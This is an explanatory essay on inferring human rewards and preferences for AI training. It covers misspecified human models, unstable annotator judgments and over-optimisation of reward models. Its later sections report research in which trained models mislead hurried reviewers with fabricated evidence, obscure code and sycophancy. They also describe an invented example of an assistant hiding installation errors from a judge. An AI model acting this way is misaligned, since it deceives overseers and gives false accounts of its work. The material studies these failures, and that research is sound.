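Tasks where the goal is already known can provide information about the reward. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using a neural network as the planner and observing simulated people with various biases as they moved around grids. When they fitted the planner and the rewards together without further assumptions, the combination reproduced the behaviour, but maximising the learned rewards earned about zero on average, no better than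 using a random reward function.

They then tried two remedies. In one, they gave the learner the true rewards for some of the tasks. It learned the biases from those tasks, then inferred the rewards in the remaining tasks with the planner frozen. In the other, they assumed that people are close to optimal, so they trained the network to plan optimally before adjusting it to fit the simulated people's behaviour. Shah told Filan that this second approach seemed to work reasonably well. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarised the study as finding significant practical challenges.

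Knowing a person's goals on some tasks does solve the problem the theorem raises for those tasks, because the goals add information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Applying the same planner to other tasks also requires assuming that the person plans the same way in both. Shah concedes that he couldn't define this formally, since a single planner can follow different rules in different environments. He relies instead on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. Simplicity therefore does help once known rewards have excluded the degenerate pairs. The assumption of consistent planning may still fail for a reviewer who traces code carefully in a test with a stated goal but skims at work.

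The theorem also doesn't cover information about what happens inside the person's head. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a very strong hand calls. She might want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter her opponent by losing, and judge from his confident play that he has an even better hand. These goals are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call. An observer who could see how she decides could tell them apart, because she estimates her chances from the cards in one case and from his behaviour in the other. But the observer would have to know which part of her brain represents "chance of winning", and that interpretation needs its own assumptions.

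### What a slightly wrong model costs

Even if these replies supply a planner, it will only be approximately right, and some errors lead to badly wrong inferences about preferences. Steinhardt and Evans simulate someone who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes optimal planning with random slips assigns a very high probability to this person not caring about finishing, while one that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns that a high probability.

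Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in a model of human choice still let a learner infer an adequate reward function. Their learner assumes that people choose according to a model f, when they actually choose according to a different model g. With unlimited data, it finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy under f. The model f is robust to this error if every reward function the learner might find has the same best policies as the true reward or, under a stricter definition, ranks all policies in the same order as it does.

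A model that assumes perfect optimality isn't robust to any error, even by the weaker standard. By the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β. If the true β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it infers reward differences twice their true size, but the ranking of policies doesn't change. This is compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' warning about overestimating β, because their warning concerns false confidence after a few answers and these theorems assume unlimited data.

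By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model also works for people who don't follow its formula, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other in every situation. This covers many kinds of carelessness, but not the example of the patches, where most hurried reviewers choose the worse patch.

Skalse and Abate also proved in 2023 that the usual models need the exact discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later, and an exact account of what each action leads to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that nearly correct values don't guarantee nearly correct rewards, although they had expected them to. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where they are exact opposites. However small the error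 in the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a person has no interest in a café and values a reward one step later at 0.9 times an immediate one, but the learner assumes a factor of 0.91. One possible reward function gives 910 for entering the café, −90 for each step spent staying there and −1,000 for leaving. With a factor of 0.91, every possible visit is worth exactly zero, so this reward function fits the person's lack of interest. Entering and leaving one step later, for instance, gives 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0. But with the true factor of 0.9, the same visit is worth 910 − 900 = 10. If everything else the person wants is worth about 1, a system that maximises this reward will keep sending them to the café.

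A wrong model of the dynamics causes the same trouble. If the learner models a coin as fair, it can't rule out a reward of 100 for heads and −100 for tails, because tossing the coin would be worth nothing on average. If heads actually comes up 51% of the time, each toss is worth 2 on average under that reward.

The smaller the error in the discount factor, the larger the hidden payoffs must be to do the same damage. With an assumed factor of 0.901, the café payoffs would have to be about ten times as large. The theorem holds because the candidate rewards can include hidden payoffs of any size. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidates might avoid the problem, but point out that the restricted set must still contain the true reward. A learner that prefers small, simple rewards would probably never propose the one in the café example.

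They also prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, slightly misjudging how often people take each action can reverse the inferred reward. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, someone who prefers A by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.01 chooses A 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. This seems less alarming than the café example, since a person so close to indifferent loses little if the system gets it wrong. The distance measure treats it as a complete reversal because it ignores how strongly people care. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is demanding and that a different one might allow weaker guarantees.

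### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with a similar worst case but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They consider tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This person differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the actions in the dataset. Hong and colleagues point out that real people are unlikely to have biases that match the researcher's data so precisely.

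They then prove that the error stays small under certain conditions. Let θ be the numbers that determine the reward function. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's choices and the model's

The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed choices falls as θ moves away from its best value. With c = 1 and an average divergence of 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. The proof requires the logarithm of each choice probability to be strongly concave in θ, for both the person and the model. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as θ increases can't become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple case that violates this condition, a three-by-three grid where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

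This condition explains why Hong and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the one about discount factors. In the café example, multiplying all the café payoffs by ten doesn't change the choice probabilities that the learner's model predicts, so c would be zero and the bound would be infinite. The indifferent planner also fails the condition, because its behaviour doesn't depend on the reward at all. Hong and colleagues have in effect made a normative assumption that people's choices respond to every part of what they want. They also assume that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and that two reward functions with similar numbers can still rank policies in opposite orders.

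For a slightly wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues also prove a limit on the divergence:

divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference in factors) / ((1 − one factor) × (1 − the other))

In their grid experiments, the simulated person had five actions and a largest reward of 3, and the correct factor was 0.98. If the person used 0.97, the limit on the divergence would be 500. This limit is useless in practice because the learner was only choosing a value of θ between 1 and 4. The case for optimism therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

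In the first set of tests, simulated people on a grid could pass lava to reach a distant goal or stop at a nearer place worth less. Some underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. The learner's model of them included neither bias, and the learner had to infer what the goal was worth. In the second set, it inferred the position of the landing pad in the video game Lunar Lander from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning. In both sets, small differences between the person and the model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

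Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended not to account properly for gravity, and often crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings, then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this network with a near-optimal pilot. The more closely the model matched the human players, the more accurately the learner located the landing pad.

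These results show that small errors don't have to be disastrous, but the tests were easy. The learner had to infer only a single number each time, so there could be no hidden payoffs like those at the café. The researchers also built the improved models of the human players from recordings of those players doing the same task, and they knew where the pad was. Neither condition holds when someone is trying to find out what a reviewer wants from a patch.

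## Do people have preferences to report when the question is hard?

People may have no settled preference on some questions. Research on planners assumes that a person has a reward function and examines whether anyone can infer it. But a reviewer who has never thought about elegance in code will still say which of two patches is more elegant if the form requires an answer, and that answer goes into the training data like any other.

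Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that developers should check whether people have preferences to report before deciding how to combine their answers. Their position paper, for the International Conference on Machine Learning, draws on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions.

### Answers without settled preferences

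The political scientist Philip Converse compared answers that the same people gave to the same policy questions at different times. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, his 1964 study found that for many people on many issues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was close to zero. Converse called such answers *non-attitudes*, which people without an opinion give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

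In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported *preference reversals*, in which people choose one of two gambles but put a higher price on the other. In an invented example, bet P gives a 90% chance of $10 and bet D gives a 10% chance of $90, so each is worth $9 on average. Someone with a typical reversal might choose P but price it at $7 and D at $12. If they traded on those answers, they could swap D for P, sell P for $7, buy D back for $12, and end up $5 poorer with the bet they started with. A reward model would score P higher if trained on the choice, but D higher if trained on the prices.

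Slovic's 1995 paper *The construction of preference* offers a general explanation. People often don't have a complete ranking in their heads, so when asked, they build a *constructed preference* from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. For example, a question about price may draw attention to the $90.

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four chatbots, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. The chatbot a person rated highest was also their first choice in the ranking in 68.8% of trials, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Across the whole group, however, ratings and rankings put the chatbots in the same order, so much of the individual inconsistency averaged out.

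Two years earlier, the same people had written descriptions of how they wanted AI to behave. When they were shown these descriptions again, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because people readily accept views presented as their own. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between AI responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected response, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. They didn't notice the swap in 91% of 200 such trials. The page didn't show the two responses together, so some people may have forgotten which unfamiliar text they chose. Forgetting a choice makes later agreement weaker evidence of a stable preference, although it doesn't make the original choice arbitrary.

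### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide the answers that annotators, the people who label training data, give into four kinds.

| Response | What lies behind it | Evidence for it | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | The answer changes when the same question comes up again | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment built from whatever stands out at the time | The answer changes with the wording | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
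| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a different reading of the question | Illogical answers to clear cases, or groups that use a term differently | Fix the question or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | The answer stays stable across times and wordings | Train on it |

Their main tool is consistency. For repeated questions, they define

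temporal consistency = number of repeated items that get the same answer / number of repeated items

On a 100-point scale, two ratings can count as the same if they are within about 15 points. Framing consistency is calculated the same way from answers to equivalent questions worded differently, and order consistency from judgments of the same two responses shown in opposite orders. Cross-item consistency measures whether a person's answers to different questions about the same value agree.

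None of these tests detects a person who consistently interprets a question differently from everyone else. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both could pass every test while judging different qualities.

### The same greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets. One came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which 1,500 people scored 68,371 responses from language models. The researchers looked for pairs of similar exchanges scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. They report inconsistencies in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. But their appendix gives a rate of 55% from about 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

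The researchers then classified the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They called 25 of them non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the change. For example, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, someone gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a person could see as either balanced or evasive. Four were measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a response that just repeated the prompt. Only one seemed to be a genuine but unsettled preference.

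These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent pairs. The classification also depended on their judgment of which preferences were plausible. The ratings may have been more sensible than they look. As Kirk and colleagues explain, PRISM participants first rated up to four responses to their opening prompt, using a slider that hid the numbers. An ordinary greeting might be rated 100 alongside three bad responses and 50 alongside three better ones. The researchers didn't require the alternatives or the earlier conversation to be the same when they matched pairs.

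### The same request in different words

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of each of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of pairs of similar prompts. They found seven such pairs and judged that, in three of them, both prompts made the same request in different words.

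| Request | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

In the app example, many individuals changed their ratings substantially, but the changes cancelled out, so averaging deals with the problem, at least for the mean. In the reactor example, one person rated the first wording 100 and the second 0, and the average fell by 15 points. Asking more people wouldn't remove the drop in the average.

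The reactor prompts may not be equivalent, because one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, which sounds less like sabotage. The paper acknowledges that a single researcher made these judgments.

The other four pairs contained prompts that differed in harmfulness, such as a mild and a graphic description of animal cruelty. In 7.9% of cases, annotators rated the prompt that the researchers considered worse as less harmful, by more than 15 points. The paper also reports that 36% of ratings across all seven pairs (240 of 673) differed by at least 15 points. That figure overstates inconsistency because, by the appendix's classification, about 106 of those differences were in the expected direction, between prompts that weren't equivalent.

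### Removing inconsistent annotators

To find out whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings picked at random

They took a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. The overall mean is about midway between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

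Li and colleagues also simulated panels of five annotators and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. According to the main text, removing the less consistent annotators flips the label for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix lists 17 flips out of 150 prompts, which is 11%. Another 11 labels flipped when the panels came only from the less consistent half. The larger figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 flips, or 18.7%. Either rate is probably high compared with ordinary datasets, because the researchers chose mostly borderline prompts.

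The ratio is also a questionable measure of consistency. Suppose every theme has the same mix of mild and severe prompts, and an annotator always gives the mild ones 20 and the severe ones 90. This annotator's ratio would be about 1, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Someone who rated prompts by theme alone, without noticing their severity, would get a ratio of zero.

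Even a perfect measure of consistency wouldn't show that consistent annotators are right. A reviewer who picks patch A after every ten-minute review would pass any repeat test while missing the fault each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency isn't enough for validity and leave open whether filtering annotators improves reward models.

### A weak preference is still a preference

Developers could accept that answers are unstable and still train on them. If someone picks A over B in 75 of 100 contexts, the Bradley-Terry formula scores A higher than B by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. A system that always provides A will match the person's choice three times out of four. On this view, a preference is a tendency to choose one thing over another, which reward models already learn. This is a good response to instability when contexts vary roughly at random and the person would be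 happy with either option.

The difficulty is that the same 75–25 split can have several causes. The percentages in the table assume that people answer independently each time.

| Cause of the split | How often people repeat their answer |
|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A and picks it 75% of the time | 62.5% |
| Half of people always pick A, and half answer at random | 75% |
| Three quarters always pick A, and one quarter always pick B | 100% |
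| Everyone picks A under one wording and B under another, and 75% of questions use the wording that favours A | 62.5% if the wording varies at random, 100% if it stays the same |

If each person answers once, all four produce the same data. Asking each person again can reveal firm disagreement, in which case a system could give different people different answers. But if nobody records the wording of the question, people whose answers depend entirely on it look the same as people with a weak preference for A. Developers could then reverse the learned preference by changing how often they use each wording.

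Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a richer statistical model could include separate parameters for annotators and items. But they argue that the four kinds of response still need different treatment, because some answers contain no information about values and others are informative only if the wording stays fixed.

Repeated answers alone often can't show whether people have a weak preference on every question or a firm preference on some and none on the rest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If we treat each answer as a choice between two sides, we'd expect this result if people had a usual answer to every question and gave it 80% of the time, or if they had firm preferences on 36% of questions and answered the rest at random. A third session wouldn't distinguish these explanations,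 since both predict the same answer all three times on 52% of questions. With four sessions, the first predicts the same answer every time on 41% of questions and the second on 44%.

People were less consistent when they had first called a response only "slightly better", repeating their preference in 17 of 29 cases, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The researchers used only the "much better" judgments to test their models.

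Discarding slight preferences removes useful training data, because reward models learn a lot from close comparisons. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a training set. When the reversed labels were on the closest pairs, a small reward model changed its preferred answer in 40% of comparisons, compared with 23% when they were on the clearest pairs. Non-attitudes would probably do less damage, since random answers would reverse only about half of the labels on close pairs.

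### When neither option is better

A person can also care about two options and still be unable to rank them. Suppose patch A runs faster, patch B is easier to maintain, and a reviewer can't choose between them. If the reviewer considers them equally good, making A slightly faster should settle the choice. If the reviewer still can't choose, they neither preferred one patch nor considered the two equal, so their preferences are *incomplete*. No reward function can represent this, because it gives each patch a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

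Comparison forms usually force a choice anyway. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will look boundedly rational to the learner. The person may choose differently each time, and the learner will attribute the inconsistency to mistakes.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose changing the target of training. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences aren't the most basic thing to learn, and that some values can't be converted into a single scale. One alternative is to score options on several dimensions and call one option better than another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. They would limit reward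 learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

For other systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that suit the system's social role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed to. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, should meet the ideal of a good assistant. A coding assistant's standard might require that its patches have no serious faults, which would rule out A even if a hurried reviewer preferred it. The standard could also allow either of two sound patches without ranking them.

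This approach doesn't reduce the work of judging, because somebody still has to spend two hours finding the fault before they can use the standard to rule out A. Standards also conflict in hard cases. If a good assistant should be both candid and kind, someone has to decide how much kindness to give up for candour, and that decision looks a lot like a preference.

Finding standards that people agree on also requires asking them. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people may endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and may respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". Negotiation could help people form more considered views, but it also gives more influence to those with the time and skill to negotiate. A standard that suits most people may also serve someone with unusual wishes badly.

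### What better questions cost

The simplest change is to add a "cannot say" option. Surveys show that answers can change a lot when people can say they don't know. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering the option, tracking how often people use it and not penalising them for it. If people use it for 20% of questions, developers need 25% more questions to collect the same number of comparisons. Annotators paid per question could also use it to skip hard questions. "About the same" isn't a good substitute, because it suggests that the alternatives are equal when they may be incomparable.

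Repeating questions to check annotators' consistency adds money and time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. If each answer took ten minutes, those repeats would take 83 hours. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that gives only a rough estimate of their consistency. If someone agrees with their earlier answers on 14 of 20 repeats, the 95% interval for their true consistency is roughly 50% to 90%.

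They estimate that also testing different wordings raises the extra cost to 15–25%, partly because someone has to write equivalent questions. For the most important datasets, they recommend repeating 20–30% of questions after one or two weeks, comparing how different groups interpret the questions, and interviewing annotators. These steps add at least 50% to the cost and may double it.

Giving people time to deliberate is the most expensive change when the task is hard. Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose, which could stop them from adopting whichever criterion favours the tidier patch. More time would help a reviewer find the fault in A, but is unlikely to produce a meaningful preference between two greetings. On a question of values, deliberation may create a new preference, and considering the arguments in a different order might have created another.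 Developers could test this by having people deliberate twice from different starting points, but that would double the time each judgment takes.

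## What happens when a system is optimised against quick judgments?

Training a system on quick judgments makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the judge overrates them. An error that affects very few comparisons in the dataset can therefore affect most of what the trained system writes. The harm would be limited if training only taught the system to predict the judgments, because its outputs would not shift towards those the judge overrates.

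In an invented example, a score equals true quality for 999 of every 1,000 outputs. The other output contains a trick, such as a convincing false citation, that raises its score 10 points above its true quality. True quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with or without the trick. In 99.9% of random pairs, the output with the higher score is the better one, so checking the dataset would reveal almost no errors. The table shows what happens under *best-of-n sampling*, in which the system writes n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

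| Outputs written | Chance that at least one has the trick | Average true quality of the output kept | The same, if the score were always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 | 3.24 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.89 | 3.54 |

Searching through more outputs for a high score improves quality at first. By 1,000 outputs, average quality has fallen below its level at 16, although the score has kept rising. This is over-optimisation, which means raising an imperfect score until true quality levels off or falls. It is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

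### Small errors on every output

A hurried judge usually makes small errors on many outputs as well as rare large ones. Suppose each score is true quality plus an independent error, and both have normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case. With both quantities measured from their averages,

expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

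The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest-scoring of 16 outputs then scores about 2.5 above the mean on average, and half of that, about 1.25, comes from its true quality.

If the error has twice the spread of quality, the variance of the scores is 1 + 4 = 5. The top score rises to about 3.9, but only a fifth of it, about 0.8, comes from quality. A developer who watched only the scores would think the noisier judge had produced the better system.

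Normally distributed errors waste effort, but they don't make further search harmful. When quality and error have equal spreads, the best-scoring of 1,000 outputs has an average quality of 2.29, compared with 1.25 for the best-scoring of 16. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind can't explain cases where quality falls as the score rises. Explaining those cases requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows as outputs become less like the ones people judged. Their example is a reward model that learns from typical answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

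### When extreme errors are not rare enough

The frequency of extreme errors also matters. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed errors can make the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model ineffective. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, yet their outputs are no better than the starting model's.

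These policies work by occasionally producing outputs with enormous errors. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t². The starting model then produces an error above 1,000 once in a million outputs. A policy that does this once in a thousand outputs raises its average score by about 2, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only 0.006. A policy that uses errors above 100,000 can get the same increase with a divergence of about 0.0001. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 2.

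By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of quality.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, and the scores seemed mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would score unusually highly. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average score. This is reassuring about that reward model, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and future reward models could have heavier tails. Their theorem proves only that the bad policies exist, and training may not find them.

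### Reviewers with three or ten minutes

The main experiment with human judges, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to spot. The researchers trained language models on two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

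The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward used in training | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
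|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on votes from an arena site | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase reflects how convincing the wrong answers were. In the second reading experiment, reviewers judging the trained model did worse than chance.

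The trained reading model fabricated more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so reviewers relied more on running tests. Its faulty programs could pass every test they wrote. Reviewers put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds compared with 540 and writing slightly more tests.

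Models trained on the true measure of correctness became more accurate and misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than the training method, caused the problem.

The experiment is less direct evidence about quick judgments than it first appears. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they based the reward on two simple tests instead. They chose two simple tests because reviewers in a pilot study typically wrote two or three. The reward still agreed with reviewers' verdicts almost as well as reviewers agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). In the second reading experiment, the people whose judgments trained the reward model had no time limit, so haste in the training data can't explain that result. The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters.

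Later studies of newer models have examined related behaviour without repeating this test. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more common. On another, about political neutrality, vague "weasel words" rose by 9.8% and misleading use of true statements rose by 4.1%. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant increase in a different kind of dishonesty after preference training, though it compared only six model checkpoints. The evidence that preference training can reward misleading answers is fairly good, but the size of the effect in today's largest models is uncertain.

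A system can also win approval through *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were sycophantic, assertive or long. A judge with a mistaken belief may mark down an accurate answer for contradicting it, and extra time won't help unless the judge uses it to check the belief. The risk is probably highest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because the question often reveals their views. A separate judge with different views would be less likely to make the same mistake.

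### Judges who see only part of what happened

Some errors come from what the judge can't see, as with the robot hand that hovered in front of an object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a judge who sees only part of what a system did, forms beliefs about the rest, and prefers the behaviour with the higher expected reward under those beliefs. If developers train on these preferences as if the judge had seen everything, the policy that scores highest on the learned reward is the one that looks best to the judge.

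In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the judge reads a log. The numbers here are invented. The installation works half the time. A success is worth 4, a reported failure −2, and not trying 0. A hidden failure is worth −4 because nobody will know to fix it. If the log doesn't mention the software, the judge thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, so the judge values a blank log at −1.

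| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install and reports errors | 1 | 1 |
| Tries to install and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

Training would favour hiding errors unless the judge believed that at least half of blank logs came from hidden failures, which would make a blank log look as bad as a reported failure.

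Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy does this when it makes the judge overestimate its performance more than the best policy does, and so looks better than the best policy. They call the other failure *overjustification*, in which a policy makes the judge underestimate its performance less than the best policy does, but achieves less true reward. In their example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A suspicious judge assumes the assistant did nothing, so training favours a long, detailed log, even though the judge would rather not read it.

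They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the policy that looks best isn't really best, the best policy doesn't look best, and the same events always produce the same observations. The central step is an identity:

value to the judge − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that looks best to the judge has a higher judged value than the truly best policy, but a lower true value. Judged value minus true value is therefore larger for the policy that looks best, so that policy must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

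Developers who know what the judge believes can sometimes correct for it. In four simulated tests on the software examples, the standard method never learned the best behaviour. A method given the simulated judge's beliefs learned it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. Even perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs may not be enough. If a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, developers can't tell from the judge's comparisons how much the judge would object to that setting.

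### How far to optimise

The standard measurements of over-optimisation date from 2022. Gao and colleagues wanted to plot true quality against the amount of optimisation, which would have required a huge number of human judgments. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised against the smaller ones and scored the results with the gold model. With d as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed these formulas:

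best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which is reached by choosing the best of about 150 outputs. Gao and colleagues developed the first formula using up to 1,000 outputs per prompt and found that it still worked at 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing.

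*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. The study measured quality using the judgments of GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat training as picking from a list of outputs whose true quality has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, so they can't help anyone find an output better, on average, than the best of 2M. This gives a limit on the improvement:

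gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the divergence developers allow, and p is the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting errors. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds about 2.3 to the logarithm, so developers can justify allowing about 2.3 more divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The 500-fold increase in comparisons across that range raises √(log M) by only 40%. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because log M alone fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model when the labels were noisy. Under either curve, extra comparisons bring rapidly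 diminishing returns.

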